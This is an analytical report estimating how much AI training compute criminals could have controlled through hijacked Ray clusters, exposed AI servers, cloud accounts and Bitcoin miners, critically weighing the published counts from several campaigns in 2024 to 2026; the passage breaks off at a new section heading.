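An independent scan gives some support to the figure of 300 clusters. Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet, found 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard on 28 March 2024, according to its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). The campaign had been public for two days by then, and some owners had probably closed their clusters, which could explain part of the gap between 315 and Oligo Security's 500.

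The Censys figure counts exposed hosts, and nobody checked how many of them had an intruder. Afghanistan ranks second among the affected countries, surprisingly for a list of AI clusters, ahead of the United States and China. Censys also recorded a login page on 77% of the hosts, even though Ray had no password check of its own. The login pages may have belonged to other software on the same machines, or some owners may have added their own protection, in which case fewer than 315 clusters were open to strangers.

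The number of GPUs per cluster is the weakest assumption. The title and body of the original post together suggest that the average cluster had ten nodes. If so, and if each node had four A6000s, the fleet would have 12,000 cards and could perform 1.4×10^25 FLOP, at least four times the estimate above.

Seven months, however, is a generous estimate of how long the intruders held the fleet. If they held it only for the 34 days between the first known miner and publication, the original 1,200 to 3,000 cards could have performed only 2×10^23 to 5×10^23 FLOP, and even the 9,300 H100s implied by the billion only about 1.1×10^25.

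### Why the two estimates differ so much

The H100 estimate is 20 to 50 times higher than the one based on clusters. The difference in chips accounts for a factor of about six, and the difference in the number of GPUs accounts for the remaining factor of three to eight.

The evidence on chip type weakly favours the lower estimate. One screenshot can't represent hundreds of clusters, and the researchers may have chosen it because A6000s were out of stock on NVIDIA's website. But an H100 server would have better illustrated the value of the stolen hardware, and a firm that sells protection for such machines had good reason to show one if it had found it. The researchers also wrote that prices "can reach" $858,480, which describes the top of the market rather than the machines they observed. The fleet was probably a mixture, with some A100s or H100s among cheaper cards.

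The evidence on server numbers favours the higher estimate. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that "most clusters contain hundreds to thousands of servers". Even 200 servers in each of 300 clusters would make 60,000, many times the number in either estimate. At Amazon's top price, they would cost more than $51 billion a year to rent, so his statement, the billion-dollar valuation and that price can't all be right. For 60,000 servers to be worth a billion dollars a year, they would have to rent for an average of about $1.90 an hour, the price of a small machine with one modest GPU or none.

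A fleet like that could still be powerful. If each of the 60,000 servers had one A6000, the total would again be 6.8×10^25 FLOP over seven months, even with no H100s. But Lumelsky's statement is hard to reconcile with the post's title. Hundreds of clusters with hundreds of servers each would mean at least tens of thousands of compromised servers, and a company that had found that many would be unlikely to write "thousands" in its headline. Lumelsky may have been thinking of the largest clusters, or of how big Ray clusters can get in general.

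Some of these figures could be consistent if a few clusters were very large. Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI* reports that the researchers told Forbes three of the victims were household names and might have had "thousands of compromised machines", while dozens of others were smaller. If so, an average cluster size is almost meaningless, because nearly all the compute could have been at three companies.

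Suppose that these three companies had 3,000 compromised machines in total. If each machine had eight A100s, the 24,000 GPUs could perform 5.5×10^25 FLOP in seven months. If the machines had no GPUs, they would add very little compute. Both are possible, because companies also use Ray to process ordinary data on CPUs. The researchers didn't name the companies, and nobody has published what hardware the machines had, so we don't know whether the fleet was very large.

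A company would probably have noticed, though, if it had lost control of thousands of machines full of A100s for months, because such GPUs are expensive and their owners usually have work for them. Oligo Security published screenshots of compromised clusters running production tasks, including a model answering a user's query in real time. An intruder on such a cluster can use only the capacity the owner leaves idle, because taking more would slow the owner's work and invite an investigation. The 40% utilisation in the estimates assumes that the GPUs were otherwise idle, so it is too high for busy clusters.

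A total above 10^25 FLOP would therefore require large GPU clusters that intruders controlled almost undisturbed, or far more GPUs than anyone documented. A few times 10^24 FLOP is more plausible, though the true figure could be lower because the researchers could date so few of the break-ins.

### What the mining pool shows

The only outside measure of the intruders' success is one attacker's rank in a mining pool, 148th of 3,216. Oligo Security found the rank by matching a username in the commands on a compromised machine to the pool's public list.

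The pool mined Zephyr, a currency derived from Monero that uses the same RandomX puzzle. An intruder with many CPU cores and no GPUs could therefore have reached that rank.

Even as a measure of CPUs, the rank is hard to interpret. Many members of a small currency's pool may be hobbyists with one home computer, so a few dozen rented servers could be enough to reach the top 5%. The ranking also covers only one account in one pool at one moment. The intruders connected to several other pools, and more than one group may have been involved, although the researchers thought the same attackers were behind many of the break-ins. The researchers also published a Zephyr wallet address, but Zephyr hides payments much as Monero does.

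There is better evidence that the intruders used GPUs for at least some of their mining. The researchers found the GPU mining program NBMiner and a pool address for Neurai, a currency suited to GPU mining. Most of the other addresses they listed belong to pools for Zephyr or similar currencies. The researchers did not publish the Neurai account's mining speed, which would have made a real estimate of the number of GPUs possible.

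The best-documented mining, which was for Zephyr, needed no GPUs, so the mining can't support the claim of a huge GPU fleet. It doesn't prove that the GPUs were few either, because miners often choose whatever program is easiest to install on every machine, and XMRig runs on almost any server.

### Anyscale's reply and later accounts

Anyscale's first public statements cast doubt on whether the campaign had happened. The company told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, no customer had reported malicious activity connected with the open interface. It told Help Net Security much the same about users in general.

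These statements are weak evidence against the findings. Clusters that Anyscale hosts for its customers check who is connecting, so those customers were among the least likely to suffer a break-in. Victims also can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale acknowledged that Oligo Security had contacted it with evidence that attackers had exploited "some misconfigured Ray open source clusters". Anyscale neither accepted nor disputed the number of clusters or the valuation.

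Anyscale also released a tool that lets owners test whether outsiders can reach their clusters, and said it might use the results to learn how widespread the problem was. There is no known public count from that data. A count would have had its own bias, because owners careful enough to run the test are less likely than others to have left a cluster open for months. It also wouldn't have shown how many GPUs the clusters contained.

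Press reports of the campaign's size conflict. VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework* opened by describing attackers gaining access to the workloads of thousands of companies, but it also included the Censys count of 315 hosts. The lower number is much closer to what the researchers told TechTarget, that the 500 exposed addresses might represent hundreds of organisations. A year and a half later, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* repeated that attackers in the original campaign had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers.

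## How many GPUs did ShadowRay 2.0 control?

The largest documented cluster in ShadowRay 2.0, a second campaign against Ray users in late 2025, had more than a thousand machines. Its rental value was enough to rent at most about 150 A100s, and most of the machines probably had no GPU. The size of the whole fleet is unknown. The figure most often reported for the campaign, 230,000, is the number of Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, some of which were fakes.

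### A new group

Oligo Security noticed the attacks in early November 2025 and published its account on 18 November. It attributes them to a group called IronErn440, which it considers entirely separate from the intruders of 2024. The group kept its mining programs on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, and the hijacked machines checked there for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and the group resumed on GitHub, a rival site, on 10 November. GitHub closed that account on 17 November, and the group opened another within two hours.

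Hijacked clusters also searched the internet for more open clusters, so the campaign could spread with little human effort. The researchers think a language model wrote some of the code, partly because it was full of unnecessary explanatory comments.

The campaign may have begun in September 2024, but the evidence for this is weak. Oligo Security writes only that the group "could have been active" since then, and doesn't describe any break-in from that time. All its dated observations are from November 2025, and the one remote connection whose length it gives had been open for 22 hours. Assuming fourteen months of activity instead of a little over two weeks raises an estimate of GPU-hours more than twentyfold.

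### CPUs, GPUs and the 60% limit

According to Oligo Security, the group targeted clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, especially A100s. Oligo published a screenshot of an A100 cluster, and the group's software checked for GPUs before installing a GPU miner. Other details suggest that CPUs mattered at least as much. Some scripts checked for at least four CPUs, and the group later raised that minimum to eight. One script labelled any machine with at least eight CPUs and full administrator rights a "VERY GOOD BOY", even if it had no GPU.

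It isn't clear how much mining the A100s did, either. In one case, programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's monitoring page showed the GPUs as 0% busy. The researchers concluded that a hidden miner was running. But an idle language model would look much the same, because it stays in GPU memory and uses the processor only when generating a response. The miner they named in this case, XMRig, normally runs on CPUs.

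The evidence of GPU mining is stronger for the second wave, which began when the group moved to GitHub on 10 November. It then added Rigel, a GPU mining program, and the group's software contained the address of a mining pool for Zano, a cryptocurrency suited to GPUs.

IronErn440 often used only part of a cluster. Its software read the number of CPUs and GPUs from Ray, multiplied each by 0.6 and submitted a mining job of that size. The owner's programs could keep running on the rest, which made the theft harder to notice. The software limited how many processors it took, but not how heavily it used them. On the largest documented cluster, the CPUs on 60% of the machines ran at 100%.

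Accounts differ on whether the limit covered GPUs. The line of code that Oligo Security quotes applies it to CPUs, and The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, mentions only those. Oligo Security's list of technical traces also includes GPUs, as do *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) and other later reports. The group didn't always keep to the limit, since the researchers also saw several clusters at 99% CPU use.

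IronErn440 competed with other criminals for the same machines, and its scripts shut down rival miners and blocked connections to rival pools. If two groups have both broken into a cluster, each may count it as its own, even though they can't both have full use of it, so adding up the victims of several groups would count some machines twice. The scripts also shut down other programs that used more than a quarter of the CPU. This partly defeated the purpose of the 60% limit, because an owner whose training job keeps stopping is likely to investigate.

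### The 230,000 servers

Oligo Security reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in one part of its post and over 200,000 in another. Its graphs of the growth in exposed servers come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Oligo says "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but doesn't estimate how many.

It also acknowledges that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders and record what they do. A honeypot only has to answer a scanner as Ray would, so it doesn't need a GPU or even a copy of Ray, and one operator can run decoys at thousands of addresses.

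The reported growth is hard to reconcile with earlier counts. Oligo Security contrasts the 230,000 servers with "the few thousand" it saw during the first campaign. According to a caption in the same post, the rise was tenfold, which would mean a starting point of about 20,000. In March 2024, the company told TechTarget that about 500 addresses were exposed, and Censys had found 315. Ray may have become much more popular since then, but such different starting points suggest that the counts didn't measure the same thing.

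A second scan, by Censys (2026), also raises doubts. It found about 183,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, fewer than Oligo Security reported for Ray alone a month later. The Censys count had risen to 294,000 by mid-2026. The two companies' counts don't necessarily conflict, because the Censys preview names only a few of the 43 tools and Ray isn't one of them. If Ray is on the full list, the counts are compatible only if the scans used very different rules, for example for excluding decoys.

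If all 230,000 of these servers had been hijacked for a year and each had one A100, they could have performed 9×10^26 FLOP, almost twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Several outlets reported the number correctly. The Hacker News called the servers "publicly accessible", and TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet* described them as exposed. (A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator.) Underhill quoted Oligo Security's sentence.

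Other reports counted the exposed servers as infected. *ShadowRay Strikes Back*, an advisory from the security vendor Hive Pro, says that the campaign exploited Ray's weakness "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally" and dates the campaign's discovery to September 2024. ThreatCluster's *ShadowRay 2.0 Campaign* (2026), a summary on a security news aggregator, describes a botnet "affecting over 230,000 Ray servers worldwide".

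Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* made the same mistake with a different number. Its summary says the malware infected more than 5,000 exposed nodes, but the article itself says only that more than 5,000 nodes were publicly accessible. It doesn't give a source for the scan behind that number. It also claims that Ray 2.4.0 fixed the weakness, but Oligo Security and Ray's developers agree that no version had removed it by then.

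### A thousand machines for $4 million a year

The best evidence about hardware concerns one cluster from the second wave. Oligo Security's text refers to clusters with thousands of machines, worth $4 million a year. Its captions describe a single cluster with "more than thousand" active nodes and an on-demand price above $3 million a year. On-demand prices are what cloud companies charge for hourly rental without a long contract.

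Taking the higher value and the smallest possible number of nodes gives the highest average price per node:

$4,000,000 ÷ (1,000 nodes × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.46 per node-hour

At $3 million, the average is $0.34. If the cluster had 2,000 nodes, it would be no more than $0.23.

Those prices suggest that most of the thousand nodes were probably CPU-only. An ordinary Amazon machine with eight virtual CPUs and no GPU costs between $0.34 and $0.40 an hour, about the same as the average node. Amazon's basic machine with an NVIDIA GPU, a T4 from 2018, has long had a list price of about $0.53 an hour. Oligo Security puts the cost of one A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, roughly seven to twelve times as much as the average node.

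Price alone can't prove this, because some machines with weak GPUs rent for less than $0.46 an hour. A thousand nodes with one T4 each could just about fit the higher valuation if the owner had found a cheap supplier. These nodes could perform about 8×10^23 FLOP in a year. But Oligo Security mentions only CPU use when it describes this cluster, and a company trying to convey the value of the stolen hardware would presumably have mentioned a thousand GPUs.

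Assuming that A100s accounted for the entire rental value gives an upper limit on their number. At $4 an hour, $3 million rents 86 A100s for a year, and at $3 an hour, $4 million rents 152. At 40% utilisation, that many A100s could perform between 3.4×10^23 and 6×10^23 FLOP in a year. The top of the range is slightly less than the training compute of Llama 3 8B. If the intruders used only 60% of the GPUs, the range falls to between 2×10^23 and 3.6×10^23 FLOP.

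152 GPUs can't account for the whole value of a cluster with more than a thousand nodes. If 950 of the nodes were CPU machines at $0.34 an hour, they would cost $2.8 million a year. That would leave between $0.2 million and $1.2 million of the cluster's value for GPUs, enough for 5 to 45 A100s.

If the cluster had no GPUs, it would have had very little training compute. The two-processor Intel server in NVIDIA's comparison could be divided into about 14 virtual machines with eight virtual CPUs each. A thousand of these machines would therefore equal about 70 servers, which together have about as much compute as two H100s.

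| Assumed hardware | GPUs | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | FLOP in eight days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million, all on A100s at $3 an hour | 152 | 48 | 6×10^23 | 1.3×10^22 |
| $3 million, all on A100s at $4 an hour | 86 | 27 | 3.4×10^23 | 7×10^21 |
| 950 CPU machines, the rest of the money on A100s (GPUs only) | 5 to 45 | 2 to 14 | 2×10^22 to 1.8×10^23 | 4×10^20 to 4×10^21 |
| 1,000 CPU machines | 0 | about 2 | about 3×10^22 | about 6×10^20 |

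All rows assume that the intruders had the whole cluster to themselves.

The last column matters because nobody has shown that the intruders held this cluster for a year, or even a month. The second wave began eight days before Oligo Security published its findings. The intruders may have broken in earlier or stayed longer, but the published dates support only eight days. In that time, even 152 A100s could have done only about a fifth of the computation needed to train the hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

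### How many clusters?

Oligo Security reports compromised clusters on several continents but doesn't say how many there were or how many the group held at once. Ray's monitoring page lists the machines in a cluster and the GPUs in each, so the researchers could have recorded the hardware of every open cluster they examined. But they published only examples: the cluster of A100s, one with a terabyte of memory, and the one with more than a thousand nodes. These were probably among the most impressive they found, so they don't show what the average cluster was like.

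Without a count, any total for the campaign would be a guess. The published evidence is compatible with IronErn440 holding 100 clusters with ten A100s each, or only ten clusters of CPU machines, which would provide almost no useful training compute. The 1,000 A100s could perform 3.9×10^24 FLOP in a year, a little more than DeepSeek-V3's training took. IronErn440 would need 17 to 30 clusters as valuable as the largest documented one to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, assuming all of their value was in A100s and it lost none of the clusters to owners or rivals.

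### First place in a small mining pool

During the second wave, the group moved to a new mining pool and reached first place among just over 100 registered miners. Oligo Security doesn't name the pool, but it was plausibly the Zano pool whose address appeared in the group's software. If so, the ranking reflects GPU mining and is more relevant to the GPU count than the first campaign's 148th place in a pool for a CPU-friendly currency.

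First place in the pool is weak evidence of how many GPUs ShadowRay 2.0 controlled, because the number needed depended on who came second. A few dozen good GPUs could have beaten hobbyists, but beating the owner of a warehouse of mining hardware would have taken hundreds or thousands. The first campaign's pool had about thirty times as many members, so 148th place there might have required more computing power than first place in ShadowRay 2.0's pool.

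According to Oligo Security, the group's mining speed kept rising until the researchers reported its account to GitHub. A pool measures the work it receives over a short recent period, so the rise suggests that the group was adding machines faster than it lost them. This trend is more informative than the rank, but neither gives a number of GPUs without the speed itself.

### Independent evidence and later reports

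Most other accounts of ShadowRay 2.0 repeat Oligo Security's findings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. An entry in the incident database of Wiz, a cloud-security company, describes the same two waves, 60% limit and removal of rival miners. Wiz might have been able to check the campaign's size against data from its own customers, but the entry contains no counts. *IronErn440*, an entry in Malpedia's catalogue of malware and criminal groups, credits Oligo Security with tracking the group.

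GitLab and GitHub removed the group's accounts, which is the closest thing to outside evidence of the campaign. Both companies could inspect the files, so the removals support the claim that the campaign was real, although the public account of them also comes from Oligo Security. The removals don't show how many machines the group controlled, and neither company is known to have published a number.

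No known report from 2026 adds a count of clusters or GPUs. ThreatCluster's summary, which the site dates to August 2026, calls the campaign active, but it restates findings from November 2025, so it isn't evidence that the group was still mining nine months later.

A possible connection between IronErn440 and another group, TeamPCP, is also unproven. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) reports that TeamPCP was using open Ray clusters, among other routes, by late December 2025. ThreatCluster lists a CyberScoop article about TeamPCP's early history alongside its ShadowRay reports. The two groups broke in through Ray within weeks of each other, but many criminals search for the same open servers, so the overlap doesn't show that they are the same people or shared a fleet.

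## How much compute did the hijacked fleets of 2026 hold?

The largest hijacked fleet of AI servers that researchers counted in 2026, a botnet called PoeLLM, had about 800 active machines on its busiest days. If each had contained one A100 for six months, together they could have performed 1.6×10^24 FLOP, about half the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The real total was probably far lower, because the intruders mostly broke into software that doesn't need a GPU. The other fleets of 2026 were smaller or have no reliable count. The biggest number in that year's news, 64,000 machines, was for Bitcoin hardware that can't train a model.

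### PoeLLM

Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecoms company Lumen, discovered the PoeLLM botnet in June 2026 while investigating an attack on other software. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* reports that the botnet had been running since April and that most of its victims were in the United States and Western Europe.

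The 3,400 figure is a cumulative count. Clubic's *Pour piloter son malware, ce pirate a caché les adresses* gives a simultaneous count, which peaked at more than 800 active machines in a single day. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, puts the peaks at approximately 800. Both sources rely on Black Lotus Labs, so their figures are not independent.

Together, the two counts limit how long the operator can have kept the average server. The earliest trace of the botnet dates from 13 April, about 178 days before the October reports. If 800 servers had been active every day, that would be 142,400 server-days, or about 42 days for each of the 3,400 victims. Since 800 was a peak, the average stay was probably well under six weeks, though it could have been longer if Black Lotus Labs saw only some of the active machines each day.

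Most of these servers had no obvious need for a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* explains what the victims' software does. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards a company's requests to language models, which usually run elsewhere. Gotenberg converts documents to PDF, and Gitea stores program code. Only Ollama runs language models on the owner's hardware, and people often use it for small models that a modest GPU or even a CPU can handle.

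Most victims ran AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, and hundreds of others ran Gotenberg or Gitea. A GPU estimate depends most on the split between LiteLLM and Ollama, which neither Help Net Security nor Tom's Hardware reports. When the operator began scanning widely in May, the main targets were Gotenberg and LiteLLM, which suggests that Ollama servers were a minority.

A gateway is still worth breaking into, because it often holds the keys to its owner's accounts with AI companies. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI services, including a LiteLLM gateway, in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Black Lotus Labs compared PoeLLM with another 2026 attack, on LiteLLM's supply chain, that hit roughly 2,500 victims. That count is no better evidence of hijacked GPUs than PoeLLM's victim count is.

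The mining software supports the same conclusion. PoeLLM carries two miners, XMRig and Iron, but according to TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*, it mostly installs XMRig to mine Monero. This mining uses CPUs, as it did in the first ShadowRay campaign.

The usual generous estimate gives every active server one A100 and assumes that the fleet was at its peak for the full six months:

800 A100s × 4,380 hours × 4.5×10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour ≈ 1.6×10^24 FLOP

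This estimate isn't generous in one respect, because servers with GPUs often have several. The security firm Lava scanned the internet between March and May 2026 for a tool that reports the state of NVIDIA GPUs. It found more than 12,000 GPUs on just over 2,000 servers, or about six each, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). But only machines with GPUs have a reason to run that tool, so the average doesn't apply to a fleet full of gateways and PDF converters.

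| Assumed hardware in the 800 servers | GPUs | H100-equivalents | FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six A100s in every server | 4,800 | 1,500 | 9.4×10^24 |
| One A100 in every server | 800 | 250 | 1.6×10^24 |
| Six A100s in one server in ten | 480 | 150 | 9.4×10^23 |
| One A100 in one server in ten | 80 | 25 | 1.6×10^23 |
| Eight virtual CPUs in every server, no GPUs | 0 | about 2 | about 10^22 |

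The last two rows fit the victims' software best, though even assuming A100s is generous. Lava valued its 12,000 GPUs at $100 million, or about $8,300 each, far below the price of an H100. Those GPUs included consumer gaming cards as well as NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips.

PoeLLM was still growing when Black Lotus Labs published its findings. Three of PoeLLM's twelve control servers were active, and Lumen could block their traffic only on its own network.

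### ComfyUI and Open WebUI

A smaller campaign is more likely to have involved real GPUs, because it targeted servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program that is very slow without one. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes intruders who installed two miners on these servers, XMRig for Monero and lolMiner for Conflux, which is mined on GPUs. They also used the servers as proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic. Proxies need almost no computing power, so the operator could profit from a server with a weak GPU or none.

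heise online's *ComfyUI servers* dates the attacks from 12 March 2026 and reports that more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers were exposed to the internet. If the intruders had taken every one of them, and each had an A100, a year of use would come to 3.9×10^24 FLOP. Like the 230,000 figure for ShadowRay 2.0, though, this counts exposed servers, not hijacked ones.

Open WebUI is a web page through which people chat with a language model. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 98 Open WebUI servers with no password protection, and intruders had broken into 45 of them. Reports disagree about the rest. According to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*, another 33 showed signs of compromise. According to Compare the Cloud's *Compromised server infrastructure and cybersecurity*, those 33 had configuration errors and 11 were working normally, which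 leaves nine unexplained. The second account is more detailed and probably closer to what Cybernews found.

The 46% infection rate should not be applied to other Open WebUI servers, because the 98 servers it comes from were the easiest targets. Cybernews also found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone create an account, and Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* counted over 17,000 reachable ones in 2025. A 46% rate would mean about 7,800 hijacked machines among the 17,000, but Sysdig noted that nobody knew how many of those were misconfigured.

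Some of the servers stayed online for more than a year while infected, according to TechRadar, and SC Media's *OpenWebUI servers targeted for extensive cryptomining* dates the start of the campaign to late 2024. A machine held for a year yields at least eight times as many GPU-hours as one held for six weeks. With one A100 each, the 45 servers could have performed 1.8×10^23 FLOP in a year. As with LiteLLM, though, the chat page and the model can run on different machines, so some of the 45 may have had no GPU.

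### What NadMesh's operator counted

Outsiders rarely see a botnet operator's control panel, but XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, published screenshots of the one for NadMesh, a botnet that appeared in early July 2026. The panel's figures contradict each other, so they don't settle how many machines the operator held.

The Hacker News compared the figures on the panel. The panel showed 17,700 deployments in total, but a chart directly below showed 95,700 in the previous 24 hours. One box showed 16 active bots (hijacked machines), and the next showed 12. A breakdown by software version listed eleven bots on one version and a few on older ones, which supports the low bot count.

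The number of recorded deployments can exceed the number of machines the operator controlled. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, the operator's software records a success when a break-in step works, even if the operator loses control of the machine within an hour. The software also allows repeated deployments against one address, and it labels the address a honeypot, or decoy, only after ten of them. A single honeypot could therefore add ten to the total without adding a machine to the fleet.

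The choice of number changes the result enormously. This table gives every machine one A100 for a year:

| Figure | Number | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Active bots on the panel | 16 | 6.3×10^22 |
| Addresses spreading NadMesh per day, as XLab measured | 139 | 5.5×10^23 |
| Total deployments on the panel | 17,700 | 7×10^25 |
| Deployments in 24 hours on the panel | 95,700 | 3.8×10^26 |

NadMesh's active bots had about 6,000 times less compute in total than the fleet would have if the larger deployment count were its true size. A fleet of that size could nearly match Grok 4's training run.

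XLab's measurement is the only one that doesn't depend on the operator. It counts the addresses from which NadMesh spread each day, and that number rose from almost none in late June to about 139 in the first week of July. This count of bots is also inexact, because one machine can use several addresses and a bot that never attacked an XLab sensor wouldn't appear. Still, a fleet of a few dozen to a few hundred machines fits the evidence much better than one of thousands, and XLab described the botnet as "still in an early stage".

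Probably few of those machines had strong GPUs. The operator searched for AI tools first, but more than half of the attack traffic XLab observed targeted Docker and Jenkins, which companies use on all kinds of servers. XLab also concluded that the operator cared less about the machines than about the credentials on them. The panel listed 3,811 Amazon cloud keys. If those keys still worked, they could have given the operator access to more computing power than the bots had.

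Other criminals' totals deserve the same suspicion. An operator who rents out or sells access to a botnet has a motive to exaggerate, and even an honest operator's counter may include failed attempts.

### Luxor's Bitcoin machines

The Luxor case is different because the fleet was large and the estimate of its power was roughly right, but the fleet had no training compute. On 14 November 2026, attackers broke into remote management software for mining machines provided by Luxor, a Bitcoin mining services company. They redirected the machines' work to another mining pool and collected the rewards. The Block's *Luxor hit by AI-enabled attack that redirected client hashrate, says vulnerability patched* (2026) summarises the company's public statements, which do not give the number of machines involved. Luxor said only that the attack affected more than a dozen client accounts and that engineers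 closed the opening within two hours.

The figure of 64,000 machines came from a social media user called GalaxyMind, according to Infobae's *Hackers desviaron las ganancias de mineros de bitcoin con un ataque* (2026). The same user estimated their combined speed at 13 exahashes per second, or 13×10^18 attempts at Bitcoin's puzzle per second. Luxor's chief executive, Nick Hansen, later confirmed the speed but not the number of machines. Dividing the speed by the number of machines gives about 200 trillion attempts per second for each machine, which is normal for recent mining hardware. The figure of 64,000 is therefore plausible, but GalaxyMind may have simply divided the combined speed by that of a typical machine.

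The redirected machines' estimated earnings are roughly consistent with their speed. Bitcoin's network pays miners 3.125 bitcoins about every ten minutes, or 18.75 an hour, not counting fees. The machines made up about 1.5% of the network, so they should have earned about 0.28 bitcoins an hour, worth around $18,000 at the time. Hansen put the figure at about $20,000.

The attackers' income would have been a poor guide to how much compute they held. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Mining-Hack* reported rewards of 0.162 bitcoins, and Infobae later reported 0.243, or about $15,700, which is less than the whole group of machines would earn in an hour. The pool kept paying for work the machines had already submitted, so the total depended on when someone checked.

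Bitcoin machines can't train a model because their chips, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), do only one calculation. A Bitcoin ASIC scrambles a block of data with a fixed series of additions and logical operations on whole numbers, then checks whether the result is small enough to win the mining reward. These steps are built into the wiring, so the chip can't run a different program. It also lacks the circuits to multiply grids of decimal numbers and the memory to hold a model's parameters.

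Hashes therefore cannot be converted to FLOP. Each hash takes very roughly 5,000 simple operations, so at 13 exahashes per second the redirected machines would have performed about 4.7×10^26 operations in two hours. That is nearly as many as the training of Grok 4 took, but none of the fleet's operations was a FLOP, so it would have contributed nothing to training.

Bitcoin miners that move into AI can reuse their buildings and power supply, which Luxor puts at nearly 20 gigawatts worldwide, but they have to replace the chips. ITC.ua's *Luxor закупает GPU, чтобы поддержать переход биткоин-майнеров в сферу ИИ* reports that Luxor had to start buying GPUs, AI servers and networking equipment for mining companies that wanted to make the move.

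### Falsified monitoring

All the estimates so far could be too low if intruders hid some of their machines well enough. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a late-2026 campaign that the software company Elastic tracks as REF3364. The intruders broke in through Ray, as in both ShadowRay campaigns, mined cryptocurrency, and altered the machines' monitoring so that busy GPUs appeared idle.

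Elastic's findings concern three GPU hosts. Eight is the usual maximum number of H100s in one server, so the three could have held 24, which in a year could perform:

24 H100s × 1.25×10^22 FLOP per GPU-year = 3×10^23 FLOP

That is about as much compute as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b, its smaller open model, judging by the GPU-hours it reported. This estimate assumes the best hardware, no interruptions and owners who left the GPUs free, so the true figure is probably much lower.

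REF3364 matters more as a sign that cryptojacking could go unnoticed on other machines. An owner who suspects cryptojacking will normally check how busy the GPUs are, and here that check would have missed it. The case also makes it more believable that seemingly idle GPUs in ShadowRay 2.0 were running a hidden miner, as Oligo Security suspects, although an idle language model could still explain those readings.

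Some miners that use CPUs instead of GPUs also work hard to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* covers a Monero campaign in which the security company Group-IB found that intruders had tampered with login records and disguised their activity as that of ordinary users. The victims' CPUs would add almost nothing to a training total, but the concealment is another reason to think published counts are incomplete.

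How incomplete these figures are depends on how researchers obtained them. Black Lotus Labs counted PoeLLM's victims from network traffic, which false GPU readings don't affect. Researchers who rely on owners' reports, or on the load a machine displays, are much more likely to miss hijacked machines. The table shows how many times larger each fleet would have to be to reach 10^25 FLOP, even on generous assumptions about its hardware.

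| Fleet | Assumed hardware and time | FLOP | Increase needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM | 800 servers, one A100 each, six months | 1.6×10^24 | 6 times |
| REF3364 | 3 servers, eight H100s each, one year | 3×10^23 | 33 times |
| Open WebUI | 45 servers, one A100 each, one year | 1.8×10^23 | 56 times |
| NadMesh | 16 servers, one A100 each, one year | 6.3×10^22 | 160 times |

PoeLLM looks closest only because the table counts a GPU in every one of its servers. If one in ten servers had an A100, the fleet would need to be more than 60 times larger.

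REF3364 is the hardest case to dismiss. Its operators would have needed to hold about 100 servers with eight H100s each for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Nothing in the published evidence suggests they had that many, but hidden machines wouldn't appear in it. Lava's scan found 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations that had left their monitoring publicly accessible. The flaw Lava reported would let an attacker crash the monitoring tool, not take over the GPUs, but the scan shows that many organisations are careless with expensive hardware.

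False readings can't hide every sign of mining, though. A server with eight H100s draws several kilowatts more when working than when idle, and gives off that much more heat. The owner's jobs also slow down if another program is using the chips. These signs are much easier to overlook on one unused rented server than on a large cluster that its owner bought for training, so hidden mining is probably most common on small numbers of idle GPUs.

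The hijacked fleets may well be several times larger than reported, and a campaign that researchers know from only three machines could be thirty times larger. Matching Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 40,000 H100s, more than three times the number of GPUs of all kinds that Lava found.

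## How much compute was taken through cloud accounts and supercomputers?

An intruder with a stolen cloud account can start new machines at the owner's expense, and the resulting bill is the best measure of how much compute the intruder took. The largest confirmed loss of 2025 and 2026 appears to be $4.5 million, which would have bought about 5.8×10^23 FLOP if spent entirely on A100s. It probably bought less than a tenth of that, because the victim was an ordinary web-hosting company. An earlier case involved a million virtual machines, which together probably provided about as much compute as 40 H100s at any one time. In 2020, intruders gained access to European academic supercomputers with more than a hundred thousand processor cores, but there is little evidence that they used many of those cores.

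### What $300,000 buys

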